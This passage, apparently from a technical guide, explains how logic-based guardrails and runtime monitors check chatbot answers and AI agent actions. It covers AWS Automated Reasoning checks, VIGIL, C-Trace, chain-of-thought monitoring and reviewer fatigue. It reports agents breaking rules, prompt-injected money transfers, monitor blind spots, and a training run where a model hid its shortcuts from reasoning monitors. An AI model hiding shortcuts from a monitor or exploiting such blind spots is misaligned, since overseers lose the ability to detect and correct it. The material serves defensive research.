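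Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted two shorter editions of the proof on 25 November. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and the readable one has about 300,000. The shortest proof is therefore not necessarily the easiest to understand, at least for proofs of this size. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, the readable edition would still take about three and a half months to read.

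Rubinstein has also drafted an unfinished 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to 13 further statements and proves none of them outright. A reader who finished it would understand part of the argument but still depend on the Lean proof for the rest.

A readable account may even describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof can be valid without supporting the written one. Links from each step of an explanation to the checked source, like those on the 14-component site, at least let a reader compare the two.

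## Reading the verdicts of a logic-based check on chatbot answers

A logic solver can check a chatbot's answer only after the answer has been translated from English into formal logic. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a guardrail called Automated Reasoning checks that both translates and checks answers. It compares them with a company's written rules, such as a staff handbook or refund policy, and returns evidence with each verdict.

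### Two translations and a proof

The company uploads the document that contains its rules. Language models turn it into a policy, which consists of logical rules and a list of variables, each with a description in English. This happens once, and people can correct the result. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example of a rule:

if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave

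Every question and answer then goes through two steps:

1. **Translation.** Language models pick out the premises (facts about the case, usually from the question) and the claims (what the answer asserts), and express both in the policy's variables.
2. **Validation.** A solver compares the premises and claims with the rules.

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks whether they are eligible for parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The premises are isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18, and the claim is eligibleForParentalLeave = true.

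An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Amazon's research paper on the service, define four of the results by what follows from the rules and premises. In terms of which combinations can be true together, the definitions come to this:

| Result | Rules and premises | With the claim added | With the claim's opposite added |
|---|---|---|---|
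| IMPOSSIBLE | Contradictory | | |
| INVALID | Possible | Contradictory | Possible |
| VALID | Possible | Possible | Contradictory |
| SATISFIABLE | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The check for IMPOSSIBLE has to come first, because an answer with contradictory premises would otherwise be both VALID and INVALID. SATISFIABLE means that the premises neither prove nor disprove the claim.

### Parental leave after six months

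With only the rule above, a full-time employee would get these results:

| Tenure | "You are eligible" | "You are not eligible" |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | VALID | INVALID |
| 6 months | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE |

At six months the rule's condition is false, so the rule has no effect on the answer. It gives one way to become eligible and doesn't rule out others. Most people reading such a rule in a handbook would assume there are no others, but a solver doesn't add that assumption.

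AWS's own examples are inconsistent on this point. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* has a policy that employees with a year or more of service get parental leave, and labels "eligible" after three months INVALID. For that result, the policy needs a second rule in the other direction:

if eligibleForParentalLeave, then isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12

With both rules, "eligible" at six months is INVALID and "not eligible" is VALID.

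AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* shows how a developer can find the missing rule. The service generates scenarios that the rules allow, which might include a full-time employee who is eligible after three months. If the reviewer rejects the scenario and explains why, the service proposes a change to the rules. The example also gives the requirement as "at least 12 months", whereas the rule above requires more than 12, so an employee with exactly 12 months' service would be another good test.

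### A rule without a condition

Suppose the policy instead contains the rule "eligibleForParentalLeave", with no "if". AWS calls this a bare assertion, and it makes everyone eligible. Bare assertions are fine for limits that always hold, such as an account balance that can't go below zero, but this one is a mistake.

According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*, any input that describes the user as ineligible would then return IMPOSSIBLE. Under An and colleagues' definitions, the result depends on whether the ineligibility is a premise or a claim. If an employee writes "I'm not eligible for parental leave, so can I take unpaid leave?", the ineligibility is a premise that contradicts the rule, and the result is IMPOSSIBLE. If the chatbot tells an employee "you are not eligible", that is a claim, and the result is INVALID.

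The more dangerous effect is that "you are eligible" becomes VALID for everyone, including a part-time employee who started last week. An IMPOSSIBLE verdict at least prompts somebody to look at the policy. A developer could still notice that the VALID verdict is wrong by reading its supporting rules, which would assert eligibility without mentioning tenure.

Automatic repairs could introduce the same mistake. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a feature that identifies the changes a policy needs to pass the developer's tests. If the only test is that a full-time employee with two years' service is eligible, the bare assertion passes it. The tests therefore need to include wrong answers that should be judged INVALID.

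IMPOSSIBLE can also result when the translation misses an exception. An and colleagues translated Ryanair's refund policy, which first refuses refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. A later part makes exceptions, including for passengers the airline denied boarding. The translation turned these into two separate rules, so a question from a passenger who was denied boarding returned IMPOSSIBLE, along with both rules. Writing the exception into the first rule fixes this.

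### Seven results and what to do about them

| Result | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| VALID: the claim follows from the rules and premises | Translation, supporting rules, a scenario in which the claim is true | Check for untranslated text, then send the answer and keep the evidence for audits |
| INVALID: the claim contradicts them | Translation, contradicting rules | Block the answer, or have the chatbot rewrite it using those rules |
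| SATISFIABLE: the claim may be true or false | Translation, one scenario of each kind | Compare the scenarios, then add the missing condition or ask the user about it |
| IMPOSSIBLE: the premises or rules conflict | Translation, conflicting rules | Look for a contradiction in the question, then in the policy |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS: the translations disagree too much | Up to two translations, with scenarios that show how they differ | Ask the user, or improve the descriptions of the variables |
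| TOO_COMPLEX: the input exceeds the processing limits | None | Shorten the input or simplify the policy |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS: some or all of the text doesn't fit the policy's variables | None, but other findings may list the text | Add variables, or filter out off-topic questions |

The developer's application has to carry out these actions. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only reports its findings and never blocks an answer. AWS Greenlight, in contrast, blocks AI agents' forbidden actions, according to Pogorelec's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

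An answer with several claims gets a finding for each, and the overall result in a test is the most severe finding. AWS ranks TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS as the most severe, followed by IMPOSSIBLE, INVALID, SATISFIABLE and VALID. An answer with one ambiguous claim and one false claim therefore gets an overall result of TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS. An application that used only the overall result might ask the user to clarify the question when it should have rejected the answer. TOO_COMPLEX and NO_TRANSLATIONS are not in the ranking, so the application should look at every finding.

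Rewriting the answer helps with some verdicts much more than others. An and colleagues had a language model revise rejected answers for up to five rounds, using the evidence from the check. The revisions made 83% of INVALID answers and 69% of SATISFIABLE answers VALID, but only 25% of ambiguous answers and none of the IMPOSSIBLE ones. Ambiguous and IMPOSSIBLE verdicts usually require a change to the question or the policy.

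### Comparing the two scenarios

An and colleagues' main example of a SATISFIABLE answer is about park admission. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to get in during the low season, and the chatbot says no. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy $1 credits for 60 cents each, up to half the fee, but then the discount is only 25%. Tax is 10%.

| | No credits | 15 credits |
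|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cost before tax | $32.50 | $23.125 in cash and $9 for credits |
| Cost with tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

The visitor can get in with six cents to spare. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, two now-old language models that An and colleagues used as judges, accepted the chatbot's answer. The solver's scenarios differ in whether the visitor buys credits, which the answer left out. AWS lists sending a SATISFIABLE answer with a caveat as one option, but telling the visitor to buy 15 credits would be much better here.

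### The same evidence as in formal verification

Most of the evidence has a close counterpart in hardware and software verification:

- **Supporting and contradicting rules** are the policy's part of an unsat core. For a VALID answer, the supporting rules and the premises contradict the claim's opposite. An and colleagues say that this is enough information for a separate theorem prover to recheck the result. As with P2, one core can hide another. If a policy contains both the proper leave rule and the bare assertion, a developer who saw only the proper rule would miss the mistake.
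- **The true scenario** for a VALID answer is a witness. It shows that the premises and the claim can hold together under the rules.
- **The false scenario** for a SATISFIABLE answer is a counterexample to the claim. It may also be spurious, like the employee who is eligible after three months, if the policy lacks a rule to exclude it.
- **A logic warning** is a limited vacuity check. It appears when a premise or claim is always true or always false, whatever the policy. "You are either eligible or not eligible" would be VALID under any consistent policy, and should trigger the warning. The bare assertion would not, because the claim that somebody is eligible is true only under that policy.

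### Mistakes in the translation

The solver's result is reliable only for the logic it receives. Suppose an employee has worked for 18 weeks, but the translation records tenureMonths = 18. The check then returns VALID for "you are eligible", and its proof is correct for someone who has worked 18 months but doesn't apply to this employee. Anyone who compares the premises with the question can see the mistake, and AWS advises developers to check the translation first when a test fails. It also recommends variable descriptions that state the unit and explain how to convert other units, such as two years to 24 months.

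A translation can also leave something out. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check might return VALID. The finding has separate fields for untranslated premises and untranslated claims, and the fake note would probably appear among the premises. An application should treat a VALID answer with untranslated text as unknown until a person or another check establishes that the missing text doesn't matter.

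To catch translation errors, the service has several language models translate the same text independently and uses a solver to compare the results. In An and colleagues' paper, the confidence score for premises P and claim C is

the number of translations that imply "if P, then C" without contradicting P, divided by the total number of translations

The words "without contradicting P" exclude translations that would agree only vacuously.

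The developer sets a threshold, and a translation that scores below it gets the result TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS. With three models, the score can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 have the same effect. The paper's default requires all three models to agree.

Models can agree on a wrong translation. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) examined 950 translations by language models and found 260 that produced the same solver verdict as the reference translation but differed from it in meaning. They measured how often various scores ranked a correct translation above one of these. The solver's verdict alone scored 0.5, no better than chance, while agreement among five attempts scored 0.863 and a language model they trained for the task scored 0.961. Agreement is therefore useful evidence but not proof, and the reference translation itself may not capture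 what the writer meant.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) reports a similar problem in a test on security requirements. It uses the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". One translation accepts any valid credentials, while another requires both a secure connection and a token that authorises payments. If the service has to meet the payment card industry's standard, the first is too weak, no matter how many models produce it. Experts judged 20 cases and found that in 25% of them, a majority vote had chosen a translation that could let a violation through.

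Acar and Goldweber instead arrange the translations from strict to lenient and use a language model to judge whether each step towards leniency is safe. Their method made no unsafe choices in the 20 cases, but at least three in a further 152. Neither paper tested Amazon's service itself, though both have authors from AWS.

### What the 99% figure measures

At the launch in August 2025, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) did not explain how Amazon had measured that accuracy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) describes it as "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses". An and colleagues report a similar number, 99.4%, for something they call soundness:

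soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

A check that never approved anything would score 100% on soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining can raise this score, and they report other measures with it.

They used 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents, and ran each pair three times. People had written the original answers, and the researchers made most of the wrong ones by removing conditions, reversing claims or combining contradictory conditions. Nobody corrected the automatically generated policies first. These are the results for the service and two alternatives, one of which, SelfCheckGPT, looks for inconsistencies between several answers from a model:

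| Method | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's check, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Amazon's check, three translations that agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Language-model judge, three votes that agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 10.8% |

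In this experiment, Amazon's check marked only 14.9% of the correct answers as VALID, so "99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" is a misleading description. Accuracy usually means the share of all answers classified correctly, which here was about 42%.

Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 wrong approvals but also 148 correct ones. The requirement mainly made VALID results much rarer, and it made them only slightly more trustworthy.

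How much a developer can trust a VALID result also depends on how often the chatbot is right. The check approved 14.9% of correct answers and 1.8% of wrong ones here. At those rates, about 11% of its approvals would be wrong for a chatbot that is right half the time, and about 0.6% for one that is right 95% of the time.

An and colleagues defend the low approval rate by arguing that a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection, since a rejected answer can go to a person or back to the chatbot for revision. That is reasonable for a bank or a hospital, although each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46%.

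However, the same check decided whether the revisions had succeeded. In a separate experiment on the benchmark, it approved 23.6% of answers after up to ten rounds, and the language-model judge rejected about two in five of those. But the judge also rejected two-thirds of correct answers in the main experiment, so the true share of wrong approvals is probably well below two in five.

Correcting the policy seems to help more. After several person-hours of work on the Ryanair policy, the check approved 45.5% of correct answers, up from 25%, and none of its 20 approvals were wrong, compared with two of 13 before. Twenty approvals are too few to establish a low error rate, and the researchers had already run some of the tests while correcting the policy.

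All these measurements come from Amazon, which has not released its version of the benchmark, and there appear to be no independent tests of the service. A developer can get a more relevant figure by having people check a random sample of the VALID answers from their own chatbot. If the reviewers find no mistakes in 59 answers, and haven't missed any, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the chatbot's VALID answers are wrong.

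## Explaining alerts from monitors on AI agents

Amazon's check evaluates one answer at a time. An agent that sends emails or moves money takes many actions, and whether one of them breaks a rule often depends on the others. For example, an agent may send a marketing email if the customer agreed to receive it, or delete a file if the user approved. To catch such violations, a monitor has to track the whole run, and its alert has to show which parts of the run made the action wrong.

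### What an alert should contain

A developer who receives an alert needs to know:

- the rule, both in its original wording and in the form that the monitor checks
- the action that broke it
- the earlier events that made the action a violation, or the event that should have come first and didn't
- what the monitor did about it, and what the developer can do next

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, give examples from a shop's customer-service agent. Their monitor, C-Trace, enforces four principles of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Full alerts for two of their examples might look like this:

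| | Marketing email | Disclosure after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Marketing needs the customer's prior consent | After a customer asks for erasure, reveal nothing that identifies them |
| Action | Event 9, a call that sends the email | Event 11, which reveals the customer's email address |
| History | No marketing consent in events 1 to 8 | Event 9, the request for erasure |
| Next step | Check whether the customer opted in | Find out why the agent still had the address |

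C-Trace's own record of the first alert is shorter. It contains the consent rule, the event number, the type of data and the decision to block. That is enough to find the action, but the developer has to work out that the monitor found no consent, which WhyMon's proof trees do show. The missing consent matters because the shop may have failed to record it, in which case the fault is in the shop's records and not in the agent.

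For the second alert, C-Trace returns events 9 and 11 as a pair. This is a better explanation because neither event is a violation without the other.

C-Trace keeps two logs, but blocked actions appear only in the audit log. A developer investigating an alert should read the audit log.

### How VIGIL finds the offending action

Developers often extend agents with skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. The instructions usually include rules, such as "confirm before deleting", but nothing forces the agent to follow them. The VIGIL monitor (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks each action against these rules before it takes effect.

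Their main example is an agent that processes video from a car's dashboard camera to pick out moving objects. Because the camera moves too, the agent first estimates the camera's motion, M, then uses M to line up the frames. One rule requires the agent to validate intermediate results like M before using them. In the recorded run, the agent validated its final output but never M. Each call looked normal, and the output passed its format checks.

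VIGIL turns the rule into one condition for each event e in the run:

if e uses x, then some event before e validated x

VIGIL then gives a solver these conditions and a complete list of facts about the run. Event 5 used M and no earlier event validated M, so the facts contradict the condition on event 5. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", and VIGIL blocks the event. This result means a violation because VIGIL adds the constraint that the rule holds, whereas in a model checker it means a pass.

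The unsat core contains only the condition on event 5, and this condition identifies the action. The developer can compare it with the rule to see what was missing. But a minimal core identifies only one action, even if several broke the same rule, because one false condition is enough for a contradiction. This matters little when VIGIL blocks each violation as it happens. A developer who checks a finished run should fix the first violation and check again.

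### After an alert

When VIGIL blocks an action, the developer's system can stop the run, ask the user, or return to a saved state and let the agent try another way.

The agent itself can also read the alert. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on tasks with strict procedures. In one setting, the monitor blocked a violating call and returned a warning, but let the same call through if the agent repeated it. Compliance improved in five of the seven models, most of all in the weakest, and agents rarely repeated a blocked call. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. It was the worst of the three settings for four models because they had no chance to recover. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warning's wording from the effect of the block.

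Some alerts come too late for anyone to intervene during the run. A rule such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation" can't fail until the run ends, because the agent might still add the citation. Both AgentLTL and VIGIL check such rules at the end of the run. If detecting a violation late would do real harm, the developer should replace "eventually" with a deadline or require the step to come before a particular action.

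### How well VIGIL works

Li, Chen and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, which judge each action as the agent proposes it, and with the language model Claude Opus 4.6, which read the whole run:

| Monitor | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | 5 |
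| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage comes from tracking history. It and Claude performed almost equally on AgentDojo, a benchmark where a single action usually reveals the violation. VIGIL caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and Claude caught 297 with 34.

In the main test, 69 of VIGIL's 77 alerts were correct, but nearly half of the runs broke a rule. If only one run in a hundred broke a rule, the same error rates would produce about 96 correct alerts and 990 false alarms in 10,000 runs, so only one alert in 11 would be correct.

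Some false alarms arise when a language model mistranslates a skill's instructions into formal rules. Ordinary code handles every later step. In one case, the instructions restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the drafted rule omitted the word "bulk", so VIGIL raised an alert when the agent moved a single meeting. An alert that shows the original sentence beside the formal rule lets a developer spot such an omission in seconds.

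VIGIL also assumes that anything missing from the log didn't happen. In one run, the agent called a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without the required integrity check in between. The log showed only the call to the script, so VIGIL missed the violation. The lack of an alert is therefore reassuring only about actions in the log.

The researchers also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of skills from companies and public catalogues, with harmless stand-ins for outside commands. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 as violations. The right fix depended on the source of the fault:

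- In NVIDIA's skills, the agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors because the instructions set no limit. The instructions need one, and NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.
- With a Microsoft skill, the agent overwrote an existing file despite a rule never to do so. The rule was fine, so the developer needs to enforce it.
- In Databricks' skills, the agent ran commands without confirming that its software was recent enough. The researchers blame the agent, but the documents that told it to run the commands didn't mention the version rule. I would fix those documents too.

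These are much the same choices as for a failed property.

### When the log lacks the history

A precise rule is little use if the log doesn't contain the events it refers to. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for rules about time and data. They used five general rules, each of which requires an approval before a type of risky action: destroying something, removing a protection, moving money, sending information out, or operating a device. For example:

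always, for every action a: if a is destructive, then someone approved a earlier

The rules flagged 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a set of 483 attacks whose individual calls mostly look harmless. On AgentDojo they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. With only 123 harmless runs, the true rate could be from 22% to 38%. Two other monitors flagged exactly the same STAC attacks, so a bug in MonPoly is unlikely to explain the results.

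The false alarms occur because none of the logs from the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the rules flag every action of a risky type. Replacing "someone approved a earlier" with "false" wouldn't change any verdict, so that part of the rule has no effect, much as in a vacuous pass. An alert that gives "no approval" as its reason would be true but useless, because every legitimate payment in these runs also lacks an approval.

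A rule that uses history the log does contain works better. In one pair of banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account appears in the past transactions. In the attack, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that flags a transfer only if the recipient never appeared in the account data:

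| Banking rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 11 |
| Transfer to an unknown recipient | 70.0% | 6 |

The new rule can only remove alerts, so it was bound to reduce false alarms. It is useful because it removed nearly half of them while losing about one detection in nine. The alert is also easier to act on, because the developer can look up the recipient.

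The benchmarks also lack event times. Suppose a policy allows an export within 24 hours of the user's consent. An export 12 hours after consent complies and one 48 hours after doesn't, but both look the same in a log that records only the order of events.

Kekatos and colleagues recommend recording 12 fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and how far the source can be trusted. Most of these are easy to record when an agent calls a tool. But the approval field stays empty if the user never gets a chance to approve anything. In AgentDojo, for example, the user sends only one message per run, at the start. In τ-bench, where agents must ask before changing anything, the user gives explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs.

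An alert can also flag an action other than the harmful one. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. The early warning leaves time to intervene, but even if a developer finds the flagged action harmless, the rest of the run may still be harmful.

Formal rules like these can't be used to assess what text means. On R-Judge, a set of agent records that includes unsafe advice and misinformation, the five rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they were nearly useless there. Developers use language models for such cases.

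### Written reasons from language models

A language-model monitor reads a log and returns a score, often with a written reason. It can apply rules that nobody has formalised, and it can read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

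The written reason is easy to read, but a language model generates it as additional text, so it may leave out whatever determined the score. VIGIL's unsat core, by contrast, comes from the same calculation as its verdict. A monitor might flag a payment because the amount is unusual, for instance, but generate the reason that the recipient is unknown. Both may be true, and the developer can't tell from the text which one triggered the alert.

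*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that people often confuse. Faithfulness is whether written reasoning reflects the computation behind an answer, and monitorability is whether a monitor can detect the behaviour in question. The study examined the monitored model's reasoning, not the monitor's own reasons, but its results are relevant to both.

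In the first experiment, models analysed code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models judged the analyses. Although the jury received the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, it labelled only 42% of one model's analyses correctly. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Across analyses from three models, the jury rejected only four of the 34 that human reviewers had judged incorrect.

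According to one of those analyses, a special character marking the end of a string would make a program reserve too little memory. The whole jury accepted this explanation, which was coherent but wrong because every function involved stops at the same character. The researchers had separate evidence that the model's internal state affected its answers in ways related to the stated reasoning. The jury's failure therefore doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful, and a developer who tried to fix the problem with longer reasoning might well be wasting time.

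The second experiment used exam questions, some with a false hint that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, correctly identified in all 22 test cases whether the hint had changed the answer. A rule based only on the final answer did equally well, because every changed case gave the hinted answer and every unchanged case gave the correct one. The perfect score doesn't show that the monitor used the model's reasoning. If the monitor had written "the model deferred to the professor", that reason could have been true without affecting the verdict.

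Li, Ma and colleagues recommend publishing a short statement with every claim about a monitor. The statement should name the property, the evidence the monitor received, and each link from the model to the verdict, marked as supported, unsupported or assumed. In the exam experiment, the evidence supports using the monitor to flag changed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

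A developer can often act on a single alert without knowing what determined its score, because they can check whether the events cited in the monitor's reason are in the log and break a rule. Requiring event numbers in the reason makes this check quicker. But to predict what the monitor will miss, the developer does need to know what it responds to.

### When an agent stops mentioning its shortcuts

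A monitor that reads reasoning works only if the agent writes down what it is doing, and training can unintentionally make the agent do this less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

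Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became much less common over the same period. A monitor that counted those words would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

The number of silent shortcuts probably grew faster than their share. Out of every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were silent. If the total rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end, and about 46 of those were silent, which is about four times as many.

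This was a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A developer who sees fewer alerts after a round of training should compare the number of alerts with a measure that doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, such as a check of the finished code. The remaining alerts will also tend to have weaker explanations, because the monitor has fewer admissions from the agent to quote.

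### The reviewer's limited attention

Many agents pause before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. Sending more actions to the reviewer can make this check less reliable, because someone who has just approved 300 harmless requests is likely to approve the next one too.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studies this with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. A guard, which is a mixture of fixed rules and a language model, gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a reviewer. Turan set these costs:

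| Action | Cost if it goes ahead | Cost if it goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With a perfect reviewer, the cheapest policy was to send almost everything for review, because the guard couldn't reliably separate safe actions from dangerous ones. Turan then simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer's reliability on the nth alert is

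r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where C is the number of alerts the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 alerts, 60% at the 45th alert, and 20% from the 65th onwards. The best policy is now to send fewer actions:

| Capacity C | Best share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything goes to the reviewer |
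|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best share is below 100% because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire, and the fatigue curve does not come from measurements of real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a person can take a break. The percentages are therefore not targets. Still, doubling the capacity from 25 to 50 cuts the best achievable miss rate by 20 percentage points, while tuning the threshold at a capacity of 25 cuts the miss rate by 15. Adding a second reviewer may therefore be a better use of effort than adjusting the guard.

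Reviewers also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three different characters. The cautious one called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Overall agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Real people may agree more or less than this, but a team should settle such differences when it writes the rules, because choosing a threshold can't resolve them.

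### Choosing a threshold

Suppose an action has probability q of being dangerous, a missed danger costs M, and a false alarm costs F. If the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability r, review is worthwhile when

q > F / (F + rM)

With M = 50, F = 1 and a fresh reviewer (r = 1), the developer should send the reviewer any action that is more than about 2% likely to be dangerous. With a tired reviewer (r = 0.2), the threshold rises to about 9%. F should include the attention that a false alarm takes away from later alerts, which raises the threshold further.

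A guard's risk score is rarely a true probability, so in practice the developer has to measure what each threshold does. Here is an invented example with 10,000 actions a day, 50 of them dangerous. One reviewer catches everything in the first 250 alerts and a fifth of the dangerous actions after that:

| Threshold | Dangerous actions flagged | False alarms | Total alerts | Dangerous actions stopped |
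|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49 | 995 | 1,044 | about 19 |
| Medium | 45 | 199 | 244 | 45 |
| High | 35 | 50 | 85 | 35 |

The low threshold looks best on a benchmark, which counts what the monitor flags, but it stops the fewest dangerous actions.

To fill in such a table, a developer needs a labelled sample of real runs, including some that raised no alert, because misses can only be found among those. The reviewer's capacity is harder to measure, but the developer can estimate it by mixing in a few alerts with known answers and seeing when the reviewer starts getting them wrong. The developer can then choose the lowest threshold that keeps the number of alerts within that capacity.

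If too many dangerous actions still get through, lowering the threshold will make things worse. It is better to remove false alarms with a more specific rule, like the one about unknown recipients, or to block the most destructive actions automatically. Better explanations might also help, because a reviewer who can see the rule, the action and the relevant history should need less time for each alert. None of these projects measured the time saved.

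## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

An explanation is faithful if it contains only claims that the evidence behind the verdict supports. A faithful explanation can still be useless, for instance if engineers who read it make the same mistakes as engineers who didn't. Researchers test faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the evidence. They test usefulness much less often, since it requires giving people the explanation and recording how they act.

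### Explanations from templates

A program can produce an explanation by filling in the blanks in sentences that a person wrote. Moreira and Campos (2024), in *A Language for Explaining Counterexamples*, demonstrate this on a washing machine. The property is that at every step, either the error code is 0 or the machine is in its error state. The counterexample has three steps:

| Step | Load | Error code | State |
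|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | 0 | starting |
| 2 | overloaded | 4 | error |
| 3 | loaded | 4 | door check |

The tool finds a template for properties of the form "always, x or y" and fills in the names and values. The resulting explanation is that neither condition holds at step 3, where the error code is 4 and the machine is checking its door. This is correct, but the engineer still has to work out from the trace that somebody removed the excess load and the machine carried on without clearing the error code.

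Templates can also be wrong. Another template in the same library matches this property, and for this trace it would produce the claim that the machine is in its error state with a non-zero error code. The machine is not in its error state at step 3, and if it were, the property would hold. The tool avoided this mistake only because it uses the first matching template, and a correct one came first.

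A faulty template produces the same mistake every time, so its author can find the fault by trying the template on a few traces and then fix it once. The bigger limitation is that users get no explanation when no template fits.

### Putting a certificate into words and back

Language models can write about any property, but their mistakes vary from one explanation to the next, so somebody has to check each one. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, automate the check:

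1. A neural network puts a certificate C into words.
2. Another network, which receives only the words, rebuilds the certificate as C′.
3. An ordinary program compares the facts in C and C′.

A fact here is a value together with its role, such as "the third state on the path is CollateralCheck". If F(C) is the set of facts in C, the two measures are

soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|

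False additions lower soundness, and omissions lower completeness. (Amazon's soundness figure for its guardrail measures something else, the rate of wrong approvals.)

Suppose the only facts to convey about the counterexample to P2 are its four causes: a request at step 0 and an unready receiver at steps 1, 2 and 3.

| Explanation | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| A request arrived at step 0, and the receiver was unready at steps 1 and 2. | 3/3 | 3/4 |
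| Requests arrived at steps 0 and 1, and the receiver was unready at steps 1, 2 and 3. | 4/5 | 4/4 |

Rodriguez and colleagues pass an explanation only if its soundness is 1, so a single wrong fact fails it. They don't require full completeness, because the right amount of detail depends on the certificate. A reader doesn't need every state on a path, but an invariant with a state missing may no longer prove anything.

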